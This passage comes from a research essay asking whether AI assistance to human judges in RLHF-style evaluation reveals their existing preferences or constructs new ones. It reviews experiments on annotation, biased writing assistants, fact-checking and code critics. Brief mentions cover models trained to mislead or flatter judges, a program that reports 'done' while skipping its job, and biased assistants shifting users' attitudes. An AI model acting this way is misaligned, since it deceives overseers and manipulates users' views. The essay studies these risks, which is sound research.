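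People changed 51 of their 372 answers. We can calculate from the reported percentages that the AI disagreed with the first answer in 144 cases, and that people changed 48 of those, 42 of them to the AI's label. In the 228 cases where the AI agreed, they changed only 3. The experiment had no group that took a second look without the AI, but a second look alone is unlikely to explain why the changes were so concentrated where the AI disagreed. A second look could more easily explain some of the added confidence.

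These rates are close to those in a perceptual task. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. Judging faces doesn't require weighing values, so we can't conclude that people's preferences changed just because they revised a third of the answers an AI disputed. The researchers also report that interacting with a biased AI made people more biased themselves.

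The AI's reasons seem to have mattered as well as its labels. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 42% of people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its label after a three-point explanation, compared with 15% after a single sentence. We would expect a smaller difference if people were only deferring to a verdict. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers generated the two kinds of explanation separately, and the AI's label differed between them for 8 of the 60 articles. When the researchers excluded those eight articles, the longer explanations were still associated with about three times the odds of changing an answer.

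It is harder to tell whether people learned something from the reasons or adopted a new standard from them. Two trained researchers independently labeled the same articles with close agreement (alpha 0.93). The participants had definitions of the categories too, but their alpha was only 0.18 before they saw the AI's labels and 0.28 afterward. The researchers' few disagreements were mostly about how slanted an article had to be before it counted as biased. Many participants probably had no settled answer to that question, and they could have taken one from an explanation that listed certain phrases as biased.

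Participants' comments suggest that some reconsidered their judgments and others deferred to the AI. One person first took the phrase "horrors of slavery" as a sign of left-wing bias, then reread the article, gave the phrase less weight, and decided that the article was mostly objective. Another thought their feelings about Trump kept them from being as unbiased as the AI could be. Wu's choice blindness experiment is a reason not to put much trust in such explanations. Most people who disagreed with the AI kept their first answer, so many of them may have had a view that the AI didn't change.

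### Experts with a suggested list

These participants were paid online workers, who may have cared little about the task. An earlier and much smaller experiment found signs of the same influence on experts. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four policy specialists identify the topics in interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without help and produced a combined list of 27 topics. The other two saw GPT-4's list of 22 topics and its labels on the transcripts, and produced a combined list of 12. They mostly merged or removed GPT-4's topics and seldom added their own.

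All four then discussed both lists and agreed on 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of these completely, including civil society advocacy and policing and surveillance. The assisted specialists accepted all five once their colleagues raised them, so they probably hadn't rejected them as unimportant. It seems more likely that GPT-4's list drew their attention away from the topics it lacked. The difference could also come from the individual specialists or the documents they were each assigned, because there were only two people on each side.

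In a second stage, every specialist labeled one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and another without them. GPT-4's precision was 44% when measured against the unassisted labels and 71% against the assisted ones, and its recall rose from 58% to 80%. The specialists labeled 225 words a minute with suggestions, compared with 96 without. They could have saved this time by deferring to GPT-4 or by checking labels that were already good. Choi and colleagues interpret the closer match with GPT-4 as anchoring, which is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show whether the specialists had come to agree with the labels they accepted.

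### Do attitudes change, or only answers?

In all of these tasks, people answered while the AI's suggestion was available. To find out whether people's own views changed, researchers need to ask another question after the AI's help ends. Several experiments with AI writing assistants do this.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without help. The others used an assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants then took a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers delayed this question so that participants would be less likely to guess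 the expected answer.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people who used an AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone, and significantly more likely to report the same opinion in a survey afterward. They answered the survey without the assistant, so deference to a suggestion on the screen can't easily explain their answers. Some participants may still have wanted to be consistent with what they had just written.

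Jakesch and colleagues chose social media as a topic because they thought few people would have entrenched views about it. Many participants may therefore have formed an opinion while writing. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) extended the work in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, which covers two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In a survey after writing, participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. The researchers published the experiments in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*.

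Many people already have an opinion on the death penalty, so this result probably includes some changes to existing attitudes. The suggestions affected opinions more than the researchers' prewritten arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves when they accept the suggestions, since expressing a view can change what a person believes. People might also have changed their minds because the suggestions contained good arguments they hadn't considered, but that doesn't seem to account for all of the change, so this is some of the best evidence that AI help can construct an attitude.

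That explanation may be incomplete. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that the shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and that it also occurred in people who didn't accept the suggested text. If that is right, reading the suggestions and deciding what to do with them was enough to influence some people.

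Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI's suggestions when given an overview of its supposed values. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the first concerns people's attitudes and the second concerns how much of the AI's text they used. A judge could reject more of an assistant's suggestions and still be influenced by reading them.

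The writing assistants in the attitude experiments also pushed users toward one view much harder than most real assistants do. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave theirs a strong bias to see how much influence was possible. *Reactive Writers* (2026) defends using such assistants as an extreme case that makes the process easier to observe, and notes that any assistant has to choose which arguments and examples to present. Even if a developer removes an obvious bias, the assistant will still make some considerations more prominent than others.

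An assistant can also change what people say without changing what they think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compared readers' impressions of people based on their own writing and on AI-assisted text that the same people had edited and approved. It found that the assistance distorted how readers perceived the writers and their opinions. People can therefore approve an answer that misrepresents them, which is a problem for any evaluation that treats a judge's approval as proof that the judge agrees.

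Changes in values may matter more than changes in opinion on one topic, because people use their values in many judgments. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifted people's value priorities toward a more personal focus. It also cites research in which conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, although those are beliefs about facts. Even a temporary change in values could influence many judgments if it lasted through a rating session, and developers would then train a reward model on priorities that the judges no longer had.

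### From labels to preferences between outputs

None of these experiments showed people an AI's critique while they chose which of two AI outputs they preferred. The labeling experiments are closest to the work of paid raters who apply a developer's guidelines. A rater deciding whether an answer is "helpful" has to interpret someone else's term, as the annotators did when deciding whether a remark counted as basing a decision on data. An AI assistant can supply the interpretation in both cases.

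The comparison is weaker for users who judge answers to their own questions. A person who wants a short answer may have a clear preference that no codebook could contradict. Choosing between two outputs also gives people fewer chances to overlook something than checking 20 boxes, so some of the influence that Schroeder and colleagues found may disappear. But someone deciding which of two stories is more moving has no written definitions to check, as the annotators did, and may be easier to influence if they aren't sure what they want.

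The form of the help matters too. People in the labeling experiments saw the AI's answer, whereas a critique may only describe strengths and weaknesses. That should reduce deference, because the judge has no verdict to copy. It may do less to keep the judge from constructing new preferences, since longer explanations had more influence in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Some rating tasks also require a written reason for each choice. If an assistant drafts that reason, the rater is in much the same position as the people who wrote about social media, and may come to believe the reason while editing it.

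We can estimate what this could do to a reward model if judges of AI outputs responded as the news readers did. Suppose judges without help choose outputs A and B equally often, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives both outputs the same score. An assistant then recommends A every time. If 15% of the judges who would have chosen B switch, as readers did after the one-sentence explanation, A wins about 57% of the comparisons and its score is 0.3 higher than B's. If 42% switch, as readers did after the longer explanation, A wins 71% and its score is 0.9 higher.

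## When does assistance help people apply what they already want?

A shift of that size would be an improvement if the judges who switched had been wrong about the outputs. Suppose a programmer compares two programs and picks the neater one. An assistant then points out that it crashes when the input file is empty. She confirms this and picks the other program. She wanted working code from the start, and would have said so if asked, but she was wrong about which program worked.

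The programmer already wanted working code but falsely believed that her first choice worked, much as people falsely believed that the robot hand had grasped the ball. She saw the crash herself, so her new verdict doesn't rest on trust in the assistant, and she would have switched just the same if a colleague had told her about the bug. Her assisted verdict is better evidence of what she wants than her unassisted one. A reward model trained on the unassisted verdict would give a higher score to neat code that crashes.

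The argument is stronger when outputs are harder to judge. People who can't see an output's flaws can only reward what looks good, and Jain and colleagues warn that such feedback may train models to mislead or flatter them. On this view, withholding assistance doesn't protect judges' preferences, because their verdicts then depend on what they failed to notice.

### Critics for summaries and code

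In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to bugs in code with a model named CriticGPT. Jain and colleagues consider its results promising but mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people who worked with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Finding more of the real problems also meant inventing more false ones. An invented bug gives the judge a false belief about a program that works, which is the opposite of what the assistant did for the programmer.

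Later researchers tested debate, in which the judge sees AI arguments for opposite answers. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of that work, debate helped judges when the AI knew something they didn't, and made little difference otherwise. We would expect this pattern if assistance works by supplying missing facts.

### Checking facts with an assistant

Jain and colleagues came close to a direct test of the false-belief case, because nearly everyone who checks facts wants to mark false sentences false. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labeled each sentence, and the researchers used the majority label as the answer key. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the researchers measured its confidence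 by how often the usable runs agreed.

Over the whole set, the AI matched the answer key 87.7% of the time, while individual online raters matched it 75.1% of the time. But the AI did worse than people on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, and got only 60.5% of them right. The researchers used these sentences to compare different kinds of help, splitting raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. The table gives the accuracy of three groups, split by whether the AI's verdict was right.

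| What the raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row.)

Search results and quotations helped raters when the assistant had reached the right verdict and did no harm when it hadn't. Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict gained more when it was right, but often followed it when it was wrong. They presumably still wanted to mark false sentences false and would have made fewer of these mistakes without help, so on those sentences the assistance moved their labels further from what they wanted.

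Most other kinds of help fell between these two. Raters who saw the verdict with a confidence score, but no evidence, also relied on the verdict too much. Raters who saw search results without selected quotations did about as well as people working alone, and so did raters who saw the AI argue for both answers. But the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue for both answers, and the raters who saw those arguments had twice as much text to read as any other group. Raters in both groups may have ignored the help.

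The benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm from verdicts. Quotations were the only help that raised overall accuracy by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.023). But the researchers tested nine kinds of help, and if none of them worked, the chance of at least one result this strong could be as high as 21%. The over-reliance on verdicts was much clearer, and it appeared again when the researchers offered other raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for at least 80% accuracy. The bonus did help people who worked alone, whose accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong was 67%, compared with 61% without a bonus. So people could do better when they tried harder, but the bonus didn't stop those who saw the verdict from relying on it too much.

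A verdict can still be more useful than quotations alone if the assistant is reliable enough. Suppose the assistant is right with probability r and raters always respond as they did in the table. Their accuracy, in percent, would be

quotations only: 64.0 + 15.3r

quotations, reasoning and verdict: 45 + 41r

Raters do better with the verdict when r is above about 0.74 and worse when it is below. Raters may respond differently to easier sentences, but Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of help worked better than quotations where the AI was more confident. To decide whether to show the verdict, a developer has to know how often the assistant is right.

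The researchers also tested having the AI label the sentences it was confident about and people label the rest. The final labels were correct 89.3% of the time when raters worked unassisted and 91.3% of the time when they saw quotations. Part of this gain may come from practice, because the assisted ratings came later and people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

In a still later round, raters seem to have practiced enough that they no longer needed help. Unassisted raters from the same pool got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the sentences where the AI was unsure, and raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, did worse than those who worked alone. This fits the false-belief account, since people who can find the facts themselves have fewer false beliefs for an assistant to correct.

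### Errors that people let through

People can accept a wrong suggestion even when the evidence is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check numbers that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables, each with a claim, such as that the company's 2020 emissions in one category were 533, and marked each claim correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the claims themselves and planted errors in some.

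People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those in which the number came from the wrong year or category. Although the main rules for which emissions counted were at the bottom of every screen, people caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand those rules, less than the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin.

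Too much trust in the AI probably doesn't explain all the errors. One table contained a correct claim but required a difficult distinction between two ways of counting emissions from purchased energy, and only 21% of people judged the claim correctly. Nearly everyone would have been right if they had accepted whatever the AI suggested. Many of them probably misunderstood the rules, and would have with or without a suggestion. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so their experiment can't show how many of the errors the suggestions caused.

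They did vary how much work it took to disagree. Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they marked a claim incorrect. These participants marked fewer claims incorrect, although they had the same tables as the others and presumably the same wish to be accurate. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct claims, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer (68%, compared with 66% for the others). AI-assisted evaluation could have a similar bias if judges had to write a reason only when they overruled the assistant, because some labels would then reflect a wish to save effort.

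People's general attitude to AI mattered too. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more skeptical caught more errors but also rejected more correct claims. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants nor a run of three wrong claims at the start made much difference. So two people who want the same thing can look at the same table and give different labels because one trusts AI more. An assistant that quotes its sources may reduce this difference, but the emissions task suggests that on-screen evidence helps only people who know how to read it.

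### Beliefs about what an AI can do

Judges also have beliefs about the AI whose behavior they are judging, and these can determine which output they prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe an agent that can take a safe route worth 0 or a risky route that leads to a second decision. There, the right move earns 10 and the wrong move loses 10. If a judge expects the agent to make the wrong move with probability q, the risky route is worth

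10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q

A judge who expects a mistake 20% of the time values the risky route at 6 and prefers it, while a judge who expects one 70% of the time values it at −4 and prefers the safe route. Both want the agent to win and disagree only about how capable it is.

To test whether people judge this way, the researchers asked online participants to help improve a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious.

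The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, made the groups equal at 46 people each, and used only answers people gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash favored cautious driving more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015). The difference was small, and neither group differed reliably from the group that saw no video.

Dandekar and colleagues conclude that people's preferences depend partly on how capable they think the car is. If so, an assistant that accurately describes the car's driving can change a judge's label and still help the judge apply values they already hold. More accurate beliefs also tended to produce better agents in simulations. The researchers trained agents to cross a grid with deadly squares, using artificial labels from judges who made different assumptions about how often the agent would make random mistakes.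 At three of the four error rates they tried, the agent did best when the judge's assumption was correct.

But the crash video may have both lowered people's opinion of the car and led them to give safety more weight by making crashes more salient. People who saw the crash wrote more critical comments about the car, according to ratings by GPT-4. This supports the explanation that their beliefs about the car changed, but it doesn't rule out a change in how much weight they gave safety. An assistant's warning that a system sometimes fails could have the same two effects.

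### Construction as a reasonable response

So far, the question has been whether assistance supplies information or constructs a preference. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that people often construct preferences by responding reasonably to information. A rational person doesn't need to have decided in advance how much everything is worth, as long as they form preferences sensibly when a choice comes up.

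McKenzie and colleagues argue that procedure and description invariance are too strict as tests of rationality, because they assume that people can learn nothing from the wording of a question or from the other options, when people often can. For example, speakers are more likely to call a container half empty if it used to be full, so a listener can reasonably infer something about its past from the phrase. They propose testing for dynamic coherence, which means that a context changes people's choices in the way that its effect on their beliefs would predict.

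In a 2014 experiment, Sher and McKenzie used this test on the kind of reversal that Hsee found with the music dictionaries. Students set salaries for two job applicants. One had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in YT, an invented programming language. The other had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. Students who saw only one applicant offered more if it was the one with better grades, while those who saw both offered more to the experienced one.

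The students also estimated the low, average and high numbers of YT programs among everyone who had applied. Their estimates moved toward the numbers they had seen. Someone who knows only that an applicant has written 70 programs has little reason to think that 70 is a lot.

Sher and McKenzie then showed new students one applicant each, along with one earlier student's estimates as background information. The salaries the new students set showed the same reversal, depending on whether the estimates came from someone who had seen one applicant or both. None of the new students had compared the two applicants, so comparison can't have made them care more about experience. Different beliefs about what counted as a lot of experience were enough to produce the reversal.

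This means that some preferences that seem constructed were already held. The students may have valued experience equally all along and needed only to learn how much experience was normal. An assistant could help a judge in the same way by showing typical outputs, and a change in the judge's ranking would then come from values the judge already had. But if the assistant picked unusually weak examples, the same sound reasoning would lead the judge to overrate an average output.

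Beliefs don't explain every effect of context. McKenzie and colleagues also discuss a 1997 study in which Drazen Prelec, Birger Wernerfelt and Florian Zettelmeyer examined how adding a third product changes people's choices between two others. The researchers asked people how their tastes compared with other consumers' and how good each product was relative to the market, and used the answers to predict how much the third product should change each choice. When people made the choices a week later, the effects were somewhat larger than predicted. Beliefs explained most of the change, but some of it may have come from salience or a similar influence.

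A reasonable response can also fail to reveal what someone wants. McKenzie and colleagues found that about a third of undergraduates were unsure whether they were willing to be organ donors, and that people tended to treat a government's default option as a recommendation. Following a trusted source's recommendation may be sensible for someone who is unsure. But if a judge with no view of their own follows an assistant for this reason, their label is mainly evidence of what the assistant recommends.

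### What accuracy scores leave out

Jain and colleagues needed an answer key to tell over-reliance from useful help. They mention moral reasoning as an area that may already lack good reference labels. The calculation with r also needs an answer key, since an assistant has no accuracy rate on a question with no correct answer.

This makes the best evidence for the revealing account narrower than it appears. The experiments that measured accuracy used tasks where the raters' goal was clear. They show that an assistant can correct or create false beliefs, but they can't show that it leaves unsettled preferences unchanged, because the tasks involved almost none.

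Real critiques often combine a fact with a judgment about its importance. Suppose an assistant tells the programmer that her program crashes on empty files and that this is a serious flaw. She can confirm the crash by running the program, but whether it is serious depends on her purpose. If she plans to run the program only once, on a file she knows isn't empty, the crash doesn't matter. The assistant's developer could have it report the input that causes the crash and let her judge how much that matters, much as Jain and colleagues showed some raters quotations without a verdict. Separating fact from judgment is harder when the description is itself a criticism, as when an assistant calls a novel's ending abrupt.

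An assistant that reports only facts still chooses which ones to mention, and checking each fact for accuracy wouldn't reveal how that choice can affect the user's priorities. If the assistant lists every bug in a program but never measures the program's speed, the programmer may give correctness more weight, as the judge of outputs A and B did with thoroughness.

The quotations in the fact-checking experiment were also selected, but that was less of a problem because the raters only had to decide whether the sentence was true. A misleading set of quotations could give them a false belief, but it couldn't easily change what they were looking for. When a judge has to weigh several qualities, the same kind of selection can affect how much each one counts.

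People have limited time and attention, so an assistant can't simply report everything. McKenzie and colleagues advise anyone who presents choices to emphasize information in proportion to its relevance. An assistant can follow this advice for a programmer who cares only about whether her code runs, because a crash is then clearly the most relevant fact. If she hasn't decided how much speed matters compared with readability, her values don't yet determine which facts are most relevant. The assistant still has to put something first, and its choice may influence what she decides.

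### Tasks that best fit the revealing account

The evidence that AI assistance reveals existing preferences is strongest for tasks where the goal is settled and the judge can check the claim. For example, a judge can run a program on the input that is supposed to break it, or compare a factual sentence with a quoted source. Checking whether an answer followed an explicit instruction, such as a word limit, should also qualify, although none of these experiments tested it. In these tasks, assistance is most likely to improve the labels when the judge lacks a relevant fact and the assistant supplies evidence for it, not just a verdict. Paid raters can do this work even if they don't care about the result, provided the developer's instructions set the goal.

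The case is weaker when the judge has to predict what will happen, as with the self-driving car. An accurate report of how often a system fails can help someone who already knows how much risk they will accept, but someone who doesn't know may decide partly based on how vividly the assistant describes the failures.

A critique that points out that a summary names the wrong murderer helps readers apply what they already want, because almost any reader will think less of a summary with that mistake. If the critique instead points out that the summary leaves out a subplot, the reader still has to decide whether a shorter summary is worth the loss.

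## How can an experiment tell a held preference from a constructed one?

Suppose a judge reads a critique pointing out that a summary leaves out a subplot, and picks a longer summary instead. Perhaps she had always wanted complete summaries and hadn't noticed the gap, so the critique corrected a belief. Perhaps she had noticed the gap, and the critique made her care more about it. Or perhaps she had no view and took the critique as a recommendation. She clicks the same button in each case, so we can't tell from her label which one happened.

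### The identification problem

Economists call this an identification problem. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a person's reward function as identifiable if an unlimited supply of their choices would let researchers recover it, or one that leads to the same behavior. By that standard, labels alone don't identify why the judge switched, because even a million labels like hers would fit all of these explanations.

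Economists and machine learning researchers both try to infer preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026) compare the two fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and report that several reward functions can explain the same behavior, even if people always choose sensibly given their beliefs.

The problem gets much worse if people don't choose sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behavior as the product of a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (the process that turns wants into actions). They prove that any behavior fits any reward function, given the right planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behavior anyway. A judge who clicks whatever the assistant recommends is much like that planner, since her labels would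 be the same whatever she wanted.

Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior doesn't establish what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one of the simplest explanations is that the person's behavior doesn't depend on their preferences at all. Someone who pursues a goal competently also behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for achieving it, and the two explanations are about equally simple. They conclude that researchers need assumptions about people that can't be derived from behavior alone.

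*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes another ambiguity, which arises when a judge has a limited view of the outputs. Suppose a program prints "done" whether it finishes a job or skips it, and the judge thinks the two are equally likely. If her choices show that seeing "done" is worth 5 to her, finishing could be worth 10 and skipping 0, or the other way around. Developers couldn't tell which from her choices, even if they knew exactly what she believed. If an assistant told her which programs had finished, developers could use her choices to tell the two cases apart, provided the assistant didn't also change what she valued.

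An experiment can't avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but it can rely on narrower assumptions that are easier to defend. One such assumption is that reordering the same facts doesn't change what someone already wanted.

### Two assistants with the same facts

Researchers could give one group of judges an assistant that stresses thoroughness and give another group an assistant that stresses readability. If the judges already held a ranking of the outputs, both groups should give about the same verdicts. If they decide how much each feature matters while judging, each group should lean toward the output that does better on the feature its assistant stressed.

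Both assistants have to report the same facts and differ only in how they order and emphasize them, because the choice of facts can change a verdict by itself, even if both assistants are accurate. The endowment experiments came close to this by changing only the order in which people considered a mug's good and bad points.

Emphasis can also carry information, as McKenzie and colleagues pointed out about wording. A paid rater may reasonably infer from a critique about thoroughness that the developer wants thorough answers. Researchers could reduce this by telling judges that the emphasis was random, and could check for it by asking them afterward what they thought the developer wanted. They would also need to check that judges read the critiques, because two groups that ignored their assistants would agree as much as two groups with firm preferences.

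### A verdict before and after help

Recording each judge's verdict before and after the help shows who changed their mind, as it did with the news readers who saw an AI's label. A judge with a held preference should change her verdict only when the help corrects a belief that her verdict depends on. A judge who defers to the assistant should change her verdict whether or not the assistant gives a good reason.

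When there is an answer key, researchers can at least see whether the changes people make after seeing an AI's suggestions are improvements. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), people marked arousals in sleep recordings by hand and could revise their marks after seeing the AI's suggestions. They added and deleted marks, but on average their work came no closer to the experts' consensus.

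Without an answer key, even a large disagreement is hard to interpret. *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026) reports that participants changed about 16% of their first labels after seeing an AI's suggestions, and that about 52% of their final labels still differed from the AI's. The remaining disagreement could mean that participants held firm views, but according to the paper, the AI may have been wrong, or participants' prompts may not have asked it for the right thing. One participant's prompt did not ask for one of the labels at all.

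The design also needs a group that judges twice without help, because people often change their answers anyway, as the ChatGPT users did when they repeated their comparisons.

Recording the first verdict may create the preference it is supposed to measure. Hoeffler and Ariely tested the effect of a single choice on 182 students. Half chose between two products, such as two microwaves, and the other half only read about them. Everyone then rated how important each feature was and gave a range of ratings they would also accept. Students who had chosen gave somewhat narrower ranges, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.055). Choosing may have helped them settle how important each feature was. But they were answering for the average student, so the result is only indirect evidence about their own preferences.

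If choosing does settle people's weights, judges who give a verdict before seeing the AI's help will be harder to influence than judges who see it first, as in ordinary AI-assisted evaluation. Some may also stick to their first verdict to avoid looking inconsistent. Researchers could measure both effects by having only half of the judges record a verdict beforehand.

### A later rating without the assistant

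Researchers could instead ask people to judge again later without the assistant. A judge who changed her verdict because the assistant pointed out an omission should keep the new verdict as long as she remembers the omission. One who deferred to the assistant has no reason to keep it unless she remembers what the assistant recommended. If the assistant changed how much weight she gives to different criteria, the new verdict could last or fade.

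Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, studied how long the coherence shifts from their earlier job-offer experiments last. Twenty-eight students rated features such as commute and office before seeing the offers, right after choosing, and a week later. Before the last ratings, the researchers told the students that both companies had moved out of state and asked them to imagine waiting for other offers.

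After a week, the students' ratings of how desirable the features were had returned to about where they started. Their ratings of importance, which are closer to the weights a critique might change, recovered less clearly:

| Average importance, from 0 to 8 | Before the offers | Right after choosing | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that favored the chosen job | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.16 |
| Features that counted against it | 5.7 | 4.57 | 4.75 |

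The gap between the two kinds of feature grew from zero to 1.33 and then shrank to 0.41. With so few students, the remaining gap may be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 82 students made two job choices and gave their last ratings ten minutes after the second. On a scale from −5 to 5, their ratings favored the job they picked in that second choice by 0.84 points before the offers, 1.56 right after choosing, and 1.01 at the end. When the researchers grouped students by the job they had picked in each choice, the shift had faded in three of the four groups, but not in the largest, the students who chose Bonnie's Best. Their ratings favored it by 0.31 points at the start and 1.19 at the end. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation, but suggest that accepting a long commute and a cubicle for a higher salary may have made these students more self-conscious about their choice.

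Some of the fading may come from a change in wording. Right after choosing, students rated a cubicle at Bonnie's Best, where the better salary might make up for it. Before choosing and again later, they rated a cubicle at no particular company. Simon and colleagues doubt that this could have moved the ratings of all the features in the predicted direction, but a new experiment could avoid the problem by asking the same question each time.

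They expect shifts to fade when people lose interest in a decision after making it, as teachers often do after grading exams, and to last longer when people keep returning to a decision or meet features that are new to them. Paid rating seems closer to grading exams, so raters' values may soon return to what they were before they saw a critique. By then, however, developers would already have recorded the label, probably when the shift was near its largest.

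Practice is another possible confound, since Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters became more accurate between rounds. An experiment therefore has to compare later ratings with those of people who had equal practice but no assistant.

### Why persistence doesn't settle the question

An experiment can't tell a held preference from a constructed one just by checking whether a verdict lasts, because people can keep a preference that they constructed. In Hoeffler and Ariely's last study, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwaves, and then rated all six microwaves used in the study. In 60% of their choices in the first half of the session, they passed over a microwave that they later rated higher. That fell to 49% in the second half. (Choosing at random would give about 67%, ignoring ties.) The students also chose faster as they went on.

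Some of this improvement may only reflect timing, because students made their later choices closer to the final ratings. Hoeffler and Ariely say that even if the students' preferences did stabilize, the students could have had less need to construct them or have constructed them more consistently. A rater who reads the same assistant's critiques all day could likewise learn to weigh thoroughness heavily every time. Her verdicts would be stable, and might stay that way after she stopped using the assistant, even though she had learned that weighting from it.

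People can also lose or revise a preference they really held. Someone may want complete answers for a nurse checking a dose and forget about the nurse an hour later. Hoeffler and Ariely also discuss acquired tastes. Many people start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones, but this doesn't show that their earlier taste was false.

The fading of an assisted preference can be informative if researchers also test what people remember. If a judge goes back to her first choice even though she remembers the omission the assistant found and still believes it is real, a corrected belief can't easily explain her assisted verdict. But this doesn't show that she held the first preference before the experiment, because she may have constructed it too.

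### Criteria written beforehand

Judges could also write down what matters to them before they get any help. Researchers would then work out which output those criteria favor and compare it with the judges' assisted and unassisted verdicts. If the assistant helps judges apply values they already hold, assisted verdicts should match the criteria better than unassisted ones. If it gives judges new priorities, assisted verdicts should move toward features they had left out or ranked low.

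Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describes a tool for collecting an expert's criteria. The expert first reads some AI answers, highlights passages or takes notes, and sorts each point into "must have", "should have" or "avoid". For a question about avocados, for example, the expert might note that rising demand has brought crime to Mexico. A language model then tidies the wording and searches other answers for the same point. The tool is a prototype, and Dietz doesn't report an experiment that tests whether it prevents anchoring.

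Experts read the answers first because they find it hard to list everything that matters without examples. But Dietz acknowledges that the answers they see can bias the list, and suggests showing the answers in random order and hiding which system wrote each one. Annotators also refine their standards as they work, which researchers call criteria drift. A mismatch between a judge's criteria and her later verdict could therefore mean that the assistant changed her mind, that she refined her standards, or that she had always cared about something she forgot to write down. An unassisted group that writes criteria and then judges the same outputs would show how much mismatch to expect without the assistant.

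A list of criteria also leaves out how much of one quality a judge would give up for another. Researchers could ask judges for this as a range, like the ones Hoeffler and Ariely used. As in the earlier example with outputs A and B, a narrow range can settle which output a judge prefers, but a wide one may not.

These ranges may be too narrow, because people can be sure of preferences that aren't stable. In Hoeffler and Ariely's study of unpleasant noises, students who started with easy choices reported stronger preferences than those who started with hard ones, but their choices were no more consistent with their final ratings. A judge who has never had to trade thoroughness for readability may be just as overconfident. Researchers should therefore let people practice on a few difficult, unassisted comparisons before asking for a range.

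### Values assigned by the experimenter

Another solution is to tell people what to value. If the experimenter sets the weight of each feature, those weights imply a correct ranking, and any change in people's verdicts must come from what they believe, how they apply the weights, or whether they follow the instructions. An assistant that corrects beliefs should bring verdicts closer to the correct ranking. An assistant that shifts weights should pull verdicts toward the feature it stresses. People who defer to the assistant should follow it even when its recommendations are wrong.

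Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, wanted to change how people express preferences without changing the underlying reward function. They held that function fixed by assigning it to participants and teaching it to them in a simple driving game. Participants lost points for each move, earned a few for coins and many for reaching the destination, and lost many for hitting a sheep. They practiced driving, then compared pairs of short paths.

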